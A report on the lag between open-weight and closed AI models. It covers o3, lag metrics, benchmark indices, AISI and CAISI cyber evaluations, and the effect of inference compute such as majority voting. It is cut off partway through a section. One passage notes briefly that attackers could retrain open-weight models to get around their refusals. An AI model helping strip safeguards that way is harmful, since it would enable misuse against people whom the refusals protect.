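# Can open-weight reasoning models catch up with the frontier in six to nine months, and how much depends on inference compute?

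## Reasoning models, open weights and the question o3 raised

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model and run it, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service or its partners. For several years the best closed models have been ahead of the best open-weight ones. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a closed model with record scores in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. It reached some of those scores by using far more computation on each answer than earlier models had. Whether an open-weight model could match o3 within six to nine months depends on what counts as matching it and on how much computation each model may use.

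### Base models, reasoning models and two kinds of compute

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the answer grows token by token. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, or weights. The largest open-weight models have trillions of them; Tunguz (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

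Developers set the weights by training. In the first stage, they feed the network vast amounts of text and adjust the weights until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or work through problems.

A reasoning model is a base model trained further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. After enough of this training, the model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, trying an approach, checking it and often starting again. A well-known public example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by adding reasoning training to its V3 model. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a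 Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* calls V3 a "conventional" language model that imitated human writing.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about o3. In a thread reprinted in *o3, Oh My* (thezvi, 2024), OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the earlier o1 as "just" a language model plus reinforcement learning, and credited o3 to more of the same training. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles on which o3 did so well, guessed that the model also searched through many possible chains of thought, guided by some kind of evaluator. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, attributed that idea to hearsay in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) and thought a scaled-up o1 was the simplest explanation. If he was right, a rival that had matched o1 knew roughly how to catch up with o3, whereas if o3 used a hidden search system, the rival would have to reinvent that first.

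Training compute is the computation used to set the model's weights, and the developer pays for it before anyone uses the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pre-training V3. Inference compute is the computation used to answer questions, and somebody pays for it again with every question. Two simple ways to use more of it are to have the model write a longer chain of thought, or to have it make many independent attempts, known as samples, and submit the most common answer. On the ARC puzzles, the testers ran o3 with 6 samples per puzzle and then, at far greater expense, with 1,024.

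A score therefore reflects both the model and the inference compute it used. An open-weight model might match o3's score at 6 samples but fall well short of its score at 1,024, and people could disagree about whether that model had caught up.

### What "open" covers, and who releases what

Many people call any model with downloadable weights "open source". Strictly, the term also covers the training data and training code, and Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* would add the logs and the decisions made during training. Hardly anyone releases all of this. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, asks for. Exceptions outside that list include a public consortium in Switzerland, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and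 released the weights, data and code together. Another is Ai2, an American non-profit institute that builds the Olmo models. Interconnects presented Olmo 3 in November 2025 as a family of fully open reasoning models.

Anyone with a model's weights can run it on their own machines, adapt it with their own data and keep it whatever the developer later decides. The weights are less useful for building the next model, because they do not show how the developer produced them. In July 2025 Interconnects judged that the best fully open models, which also disclose how they were trained, were only then catching up with the original GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023. A gap of six to nine months is therefore only worth discussing for open-weight models.

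Who leads in open weights has changed since o3. The models that people argued about used to be Meta's Llama series almost every time. By February 2026 Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, could write that all the open models under discussion in the previous year had come from China. Four Chinese developers account for much of this:

- Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*
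- DeepSeek, with V3, R1 and now the V4 series
- Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 tops the open-weight ranking for cybersecurity in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*
- Alibaba, with the Qwen family, which Lambert calls the default for language-model research

American companies have been returning to open weights. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. State of AI put their reasoning close to that of OpenAI's closed o4-mini. Interconnects reported Meta's return to open weights in October 2026. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a reasoning model for software work, as "fully open-weights", which does not imply that the training data is open.

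### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It announced o3 fourteen weeks later, on the last of twelve days of product news, skipping the name o2 because of a possible trademark conflict. The scores startled people who followed the field closely. o3 got 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which the best previous result was about 2%. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which runs that test, had expected a score that high to take about a year longer. OpenAI also reported that o3 had a rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, which would place it among the top 200 or so human competitors. On the ARC puzzles, o3 scored 87.5% at the highest budget, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

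When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, only safety researchers could apply for access, and the company had not confirmed a release date (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, along with the smaller o4-mini, but the public version differed somewhat from the model it had announced. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, reports that the public version scored 53% at the medium setting. "Matching o3" could therefore mean matching either the December preview, which used a very large compute budget, or the April product, which used an ordinary one. The starting date also depends on the definition of the frontier. If it is the best score of any publicly available model, o3 joined it in April; if announced results count, o3 joined it in December.

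The dates also affect how fast the frontier seems to have moved. OpenAI's Jason Wei contrasted the three months between o1 and o3 with the one to two years that a new generation of base models used to take. thezvi thought four to five months was more accurate, because OpenAI had held o1 back for safety testing but announced o3 before its safety testing began. thezvi also thought OpenAI was unlikely to repeat the jump at the same speed, because part of it came from spending over $1,000 on a task, and few tasks justify spending ten times that.

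In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights. By Raschka's count, the first closed model with an equal score came out 130 days earlier, which matches the release date of o1-preview. An open-weight developer had followed OpenAI into reasoning models in a little over four months, and the next question was whether it could also catch up with o3. The Decoder, reporting on R1, suggested that DeepSeek's next release could close that gap if the company kept up its pace and its training methods could produce the kind of improvement OpenAI had achieved in three months.

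### Why the length of the gap matters

Haydn Belfield, in one of the reactions that thezvi collected, argued that o1 and o3 ended a period in which a billionaire and an ordinary user had the same quality of AI, because people who could pay for more inference compute would now get better answers. thezvi was not very concerned, because a hundred times the money might buy an answer 10% or 25% better. Others in the same exchange expected prices to fall quickly anyway. Open weights solve part of Belfield's problem by letting many companies compete to host the same model and letting a hospital or a ministry run it without sending data to anyone. But somebody still has to pay for the inference on any hardware, including all thousand attempts if a model needs that many to solve a problem.

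The gap determines how long developers can make money from a lead. Lambert describes a market in which people pay for the best closed model because nothing else can do what it does, until an open-weight model can do the same things and the price drops sharply. A short gap leaves developers little time to recover what they spent to get ahead. Open-weight models already carry a lot of traffic in some places. According to Mozilla, they made up eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. That sample is selective because it excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

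Governments have also based policy on the assumption of a lead. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, judged R1 competitive with OpenAI's models. R1 shows that the controls did not keep DeepSeek years behind, but one model is not enough to tell whether they slowed it down.

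Safety measures depend more directly on the gap. A developer can monitor a closed model, refuse requests or withdraw it. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for gpt-oss that it could do none of this once the weights were out, and that determined attackers could retrain the model to get around its refusals. Restricting a dangerous ability in a closed model therefore offers protection for about as long as it takes an open-weight model to acquire the same ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

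### Three things that "closing the gap" can mean

People who say that open models are closing the gap may mean that open models will match a fixed model, such as o3. If open-weight models keep improving at all, they will probably do so eventually, and only the date is in doubt. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, measures the gap this way across successive eras of AI development. It finds that in each era open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began the era.

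They may instead mean that open-weight models stay a constant distance behind a moving frontier. Lambert thinks this is by far the most likely outcome, with the best open models continuing to trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. He is impatient with the excitement, every four to six months, over a new release that has supposedly almost caught up.

Catching up may also mean drawing level, so that the best model available is one that anyone can download. In *Prediction*, Dborin studied a plot of the gap and predicted that this would happen on 3 December 2026. Raschka published his own comparison that day, and the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

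Let F(t) be the best score of any closed model at time t, and O(t) the best score of any open-weight model. Matching o3 means that O(t) reaches o3's score, s. Staying L months behind means that O(t) = F(t − L). Drawing level means that O(t) ≥ F(t). If open-weight models stay L months behind, they will match every closed model, including o3, L months after it appears, but they will never draw level. Matching o3 after seven months, however, would be little evidence of how long its successors would stay ahead.

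Open-weight models can also fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind the frontier. Suppose the frontier gains 12 points a year on some test and open-weight models are six months behind, which leaves them 6 points short. If the frontier speeds up to 24 points a year and the delay stays at six months, they are 12 points short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a real example of how the two measures can differ. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines many benchmarks. That matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time scored 60.

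### Where six to nine months comes from

No identifiable source predicted that an open-weight model would match o3 in six to nine months, but the same figure appears in two related debates. *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that Lee Kai-fu, head of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told Reuters in March 2025 that China had previously been six to nine months behind the United States and was now perhaps three months behind in some areas. But Lee was comparing countries, and that gap differs from the one between open and closed models because American companies also release open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Lambert's figure of six to nine months, from February 2026, does compare open with closed models, but it describes an ongoing gap and came more than a year after the o3 announcement.

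One estimate from the week of the announcement was much slower. The researcher known as Davidad, whom thezvi quotes, estimated from experience that when he had a new idea, someone at a leading lab would have it within a quarter, and someone in academia or open source would publish it within one to two years. His estimate covered only ideas, and turning a published idea into a trained model takes more time.

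Six to nine months is best treated as a hypothesis that no particular person has committed to. If it is right, an open-weight model should have matched o3 between 20 June and 20 September 2025, counting from o3's announcement, or between October 2025 and January 2026, counting from its public release.

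## How the lag is measured and how large it is

Estimates published since October 2025 put open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones. Part of the spread is real, because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some abilities than in others. Much of the rest comes from choices about when to start counting, which tests to use and how to treat near-ties, each of which can move an estimate by months.

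### Lag at release, lag today and score gap

Take an open-weight model that scores s on some test, and let D be the day its developer publishes the weights. Let T(s) be the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least s. F(t) and O(t) are again the best closed and the best open-weight scores on day t. Then:

- Lag at release = D − T(s)
- Lag today = t − T(O(t))
- Score gap = F(t) − O(t)

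Raschka gives an example of all three. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Kimi's release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and Kimi's score had not changed. The score gap on that date was 31 points, because Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368.

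The current lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's count. Moonshot had scheduled its weights for release on 27 July, 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If no better open-weight model appeared in between, the lag climbed to 194 days by 3 November and fell to 64 the next day with K3.1 Pro. Someone who always ran the best open-weight model would then have been about 145 days behind on average over those 100 days. That is nearly five months, compared with the two or three months that launch-day figures suggest.

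The launch date is open to dispute. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro into its apps on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company can check its numbers until the weights are out. Using the October date instead of the November one would cut the lag from 64 days to 53.

Raschka's other launch-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo was the highest-scoring American open-weight model, so a buyer who could not use Chinese models was about six months behind the frontier rather than three.

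### How an index merges benchmarks

No single benchmark can measure lag for long, because most models fail nearly all of its questions when it is new and most pass nearly all of them a year or two later. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, using statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams.

The simplest version comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

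pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

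Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) follows the same principle. The fit estimates both each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so Epoch can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting GPT-5 at 150 and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

Each new benchmark or model changes the fit, which also changes the scores of older models. In the data that Epoch AI published in October 2025, o3 scored about 144, six points below GPT-5. In the data behind the May 2026 update, it scored 147, less than three points below GPT-5, although neither model had changed. Estimates of how long o3 stayed ahead of open-weight models can therefore shift by months between versions of the index.

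### How an eight-point gap can be a four-month lag

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch compared the best closed and open-weight scores over time, starting in January 2023. It measured the lag as the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The gap in scores at any one time averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was no gap, such as when Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

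In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the measurement for January to May of that year and estimated a gap of four months and 8 points. This is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had also changed its method to average over days instead of over scores.

The two May figures seem inconsistent. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9), but Epoch reports a lag of four months.

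The main reason is that Epoch counts near-ties as catching up. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having caught up, even if it lost in all the others. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

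The measured lag can depend heavily on the rule, as it does for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 and which has an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so a strict comparison gives a lag of five months. But the interval around K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159. If the resamples could not separate K2.6 from Gemini 3 Pro or the slightly stronger GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and the first significantly better models were those of early February 2026, the lag would be two and a half months.

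Six months is still slightly less than seven, but the difference means little because the confidence interval for the score gap runs from 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at the average speed. The two measures can also differ on a given day because the frontier moves in steps. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the best closed score rose from 157.7 to 159.4. K2.6's score gap grew that day by 1.7 points, which would normally take the frontier six weeks, while its lag grew by only one day.

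The 5% rule makes it easier for open-weight models that have taken fewer tests to count as tied, because fewer results mean a wider interval. The interval for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, for example, ran from 133 to 147, almost the whole distance between GPT-4o and o3. The six-month figure is better for comparison with other estimates, since most of them require the open-weight model to equal or beat the closed one.

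Epoch has found longer lags when it looked at individual abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a version of the index restricted to cybersecurity, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch put the lag at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models look at 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. Scores on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. If they rose steadily, a model seven months behind would have scored about 36 percentage points lower, a gap large enough for users to notice.

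### Public tests and private tests

Anyone can read the questions of a public benchmark, so they and their answers can end up in a model's training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also tune a model to the test on purpose, for instance by building reinforcement-learning exercises that closely resemble it. Both raise the model's score by more than they raise its ability. If this happens more with open-weight models than with closed ones, public benchmarks understate the lag.

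*How far behind are open models?*, a study that the team behind the WeirdML benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, tried to measure the lag on 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public. For most benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 measured gaps. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

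The method gives longer lags than Raschka's even on identical data, because when an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the method records a lag for each, including those that closed models reached long before. A reader of the study asked how adding DeepSeek V4 Pro's CAISI result on the second set of ARC puzzles would affect the data. The reader calculated, and one of the study's writers agreed, that the release would close a gap of five months to three closed models from November 2025 and another of eight or nine months to closed models from the summer and autumn before. Raschka's method would give only the five months. The same reader had objected that the study showed Kimi K2.5 as ten months behind, though closed models had passed its score more recently than that. The reply was that ten months was the length of the gap K2.5 had closed, not how far behind K2.5 itself was.

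This cannot explain the difference between public and private tests, because the team treated both in the same way. Other problems might:

- Outside companies often host open-weight models for private tests, so that the questions stay away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the score.
- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems.
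- Testers send the private ARC puzzles to closed models through the developers' own servers, which gives those developers at least a chance to see them.
- No benchmark has tested every model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would have changed a result, and the team overruled it in some cases.

All but the last would make the private lag look too long, as the study acknowledges. The study also mentions a bias towards whichever side has more models tested, since the first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck.

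In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI addressed the hosting problem by running the weights on its own servers. It first checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between the two results.

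In CAISI's table, V4 is further behind Opus 4.6 on a private software test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek trained V4 to do well on public tests, but OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 mini had nearly the same two scores as V4, 73% and 41%, which gives some reason to doubt that explanation. PortBench may be a harder test on which weaker models of any kind fall behind, while SWE-bench Verified no longer separates them well. Three of the public mathematics tests separate models even less, with V4 scoring between 96% and 97% on each.

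Private tests show a longer lag for at least two reasons, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. First, some public scores are probably inflated. Epoch agrees, and warns that this may make its own lag estimates too short. Second, private tests tend to be newer and harder, so they show differences between models that easier tests miss. Both are reasons to use the longer figure when considering a model for unfamiliar, difficult work.

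METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, privately measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, the last Chinese model that METR had tested by spring 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2 of November 2025, with a time horizon of 58 minutes. That was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025, so the lag was a little over eight months. This is consistent with the other private tests, but it comes from one model, and Moonshot has since published several better ones.

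### What the government testers found

CAISI compares American with Chinese models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares closed with open-weight ones. In practice the two comparisons have been nearly the same, because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. Both institutes tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

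In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured the lag with two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The second is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the range, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the longer lag as the weaker evidence.

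Together with a comparison described earlier, GLM-5.2 has at least six different lags:

| Who compared, and on what | Closed model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
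| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The developer's own claim gives the shortest lag and long tasks in an unfamiliar environment give the longest, roughly as one would expect. The two institutes also agree on the lag for ordinary cyber tasks, although they used different tasks.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its range of four to seven months suggests that open-weight models had gained ground in cybersecurity. The LessWrong study found the opposite trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a third estimate, which falls inside AISI's range. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind. The best models' time horizon in that study also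 happened to be doubling every 5.7 months, so an open model could manage attacks about half as long as the best closed model could.

Later tests show that the lag can vary between tasks, which a single number of months would hide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. But on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41.

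The most recent result dates from 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as a closed model from June 2026 on three new ranges with stronger defences. That puts the lag at about five months, counting to the publication of the weights, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. However, Maier reported, citing Moonshot's announcement, that the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, so the model could perhaps have done better without that change.

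### How the choice of index changes the answer

DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, is the clearest example of a model whose lag depends on the index. yaroslavvb used version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index for models of every age and found V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which was then 9.8 months old. This was the widest gap in the series. SemiAnalysis instead combined four tests popular before reasoning models appeared, covering school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, which SemiAnalysis called a match.

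Measured in months, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so "level with GPT-4o" still means a lag of about seven and a half months. Epoch's index puts V3 much closer to the frontier. In the October 2025 data, V3 scored 132.3, three points above GPT-4o. The first closed models to pass that score were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which were three and a half months old when V3 came out. Depending on the measure, V3 was therefore 3.5, 7.5 or 9.8 months behind.

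The 9.8-month figure is probably the least trustworthy. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index consists of tests that were hard in 2026. Old models fail most of them, so their ranking depends on small differences between low scores. yaroslavvb left out Solar Mini, an obscure model from early 2024, because the index ranked it above several models that were plainly better at the time. For long-term comparisons, Raschka used the Progress Index instead because the Intelligence Index's tests change between versions.

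SemiAnalysis argues that no single set of tests can cover the whole history. It divides the years since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and gives each era its own benchmarks. This keeps old models from failing every test, but it gives more influence to whoever chooses the tests, and SemiAnalysis admits that it relied partly on personal taste. It also admits that its staff preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on the agent tests. If people who can use either model keep choosing the one with the lower score, the tests don't measure something that matters to them.

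Kimi K3 got equally contradictory results from other testers that July. Arena ranks models by having people vote for the better of two answers. In Arena's text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In front-end coding (building web pages and their controls), it beat every closed model, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so open-weight models had no lag on that ranking. Raschka's index put Kimi K3 three months behind, and the two government institutes found it far behind in cyberattacks. Building a web page that people prefer and breaking into a network are very different tasks, so all three results can be right.

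Which closed model is at the frontier also depends on the skill being measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead on the general ECI and on a math version of it, but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on a software engineering version. An open-weight model that matched Astra's software score would have caught up in software with the company that leads overall, but would still be behind Fable 5.1.

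### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags are counted from the day a closed model became publicly available. Its developer had the model earlier and used the time for safety testing, product preparation or its own research. Open-weight developers also wait before release, though they usually have less testing to do. If the closed developer held its model for a days after training and the open-weight developer held its own for b days, the lag between the two companies' abilities is the measured lag plus a − b.

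Correcting for the time between training and release can change the measured lag substantially. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. It assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use the model as Claude Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. Counted from the end of Mythos's training, Amazon was about 289 days (nine and a half months) behind, minus however long it held Ergo before releasing it. The 175-day figure is still the right one for customers, who couldn't buy Fable 5 before its release, but 289 is closer for a government asking how far one country's research is ahead of another's.

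Long delays alone do not explain why the measured lag has shortened. GPT-4's delay was longer than Mythos's, so adding the delays back would lengthen the older lags more than the recent ones.

Some models stay restricted after their developers announce them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. On ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome's flaws, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The gap is about 19 points if only public models count and 36 if Mythos Preview is included.

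The restriction also affects the date from which the lag is counted. In late September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete working attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their finding does not imply that GLM-5.3 is as good at this as Mythos Preview. A lag counted from public release would start only in June, when Fable 5 came out, but the organisations that received Mythos Preview had been able to prepare since April.

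## How spending more compute on an answer raises a score

All the lags above are measured by comparing scores, and a tester can raise a model's score without changing the model by letting it use more computation on each question. The five usual ways of doing this all make answers more expensive. How much they help depends largely on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### A longer chain of thought

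In the simplest method, the model is given a problem and a token limit, and returns one answer. Generating each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. A chain of thought 30 times as long therefore takes at least 30 times as much compute, but it gives the model room for more attempts and checks.

Models need training to make good use of the extra length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of this training from the effect of length. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming Anthropic had built one from the other. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the reasoning model scored 34 points higher. Only 6 of those points remained when Ord compared the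 models at the same number of tokens. The other 28, or 82%, came from writing up to 30 times as much. Extra length accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 92% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. These figures come from a single pair of models, and the 92% figure relies on a straight trend line that can't continue as scores approach 100%.

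Longer reasoning eventually stops improving a model's answers and can make them worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment in which forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped made its answers more scattered and less accurate.

### Majority vote

Majority voting samples many responses from a model and returns the most common final answer. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, so it is of little use for essays. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early experiment in which voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

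Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of its samples and each of seven wrong answers in 10%. A vote among three samples, with ties broken at random, is right 34% of the time. Among 100 samples, the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong answer about 10. The standard deviation of that 20-vote lead is 6, so the right answer wins more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose one wrong answer appears in 35% of samples, the right answer in 20%, and three other wrong answers in 15% each. Taking more samples makes the most common answer more likely to win the vote, and here that answer is wrong. A single sample is right 20% of the time, a vote among three samples is right 19% of the time, and a vote among 100 is right only about 2% of the time.

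With enough samples, a vote nearly always returns the model's most common answer, so the score on a benchmark levels off at the share of problems where that answer is right. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that the right answer can win with 20% of the samples if the wrong answers all differ, but needs more than half if the wrong answers are all the same.

Voting often hurts on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond from two small models without reasoning training. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot. Agreement among the samples was not a reliable sign that the vote was right. Even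 on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

Althoubi measured the effect of reasoning with Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off without any change to the weights. On one set of MATH problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49% when the larger model reasoned, which makes a vote more likely to pick a wrong answer. But across the five benchmarks, reasoning also cut the share of problems on which the model was usually wrong from 37% to 14%. On the MATH problems, an eight-sample vote removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. With reasoning, this raised the score by only about one point, because the models were already right 95% of the time.

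### Best-of-n selection and the problem of choosing

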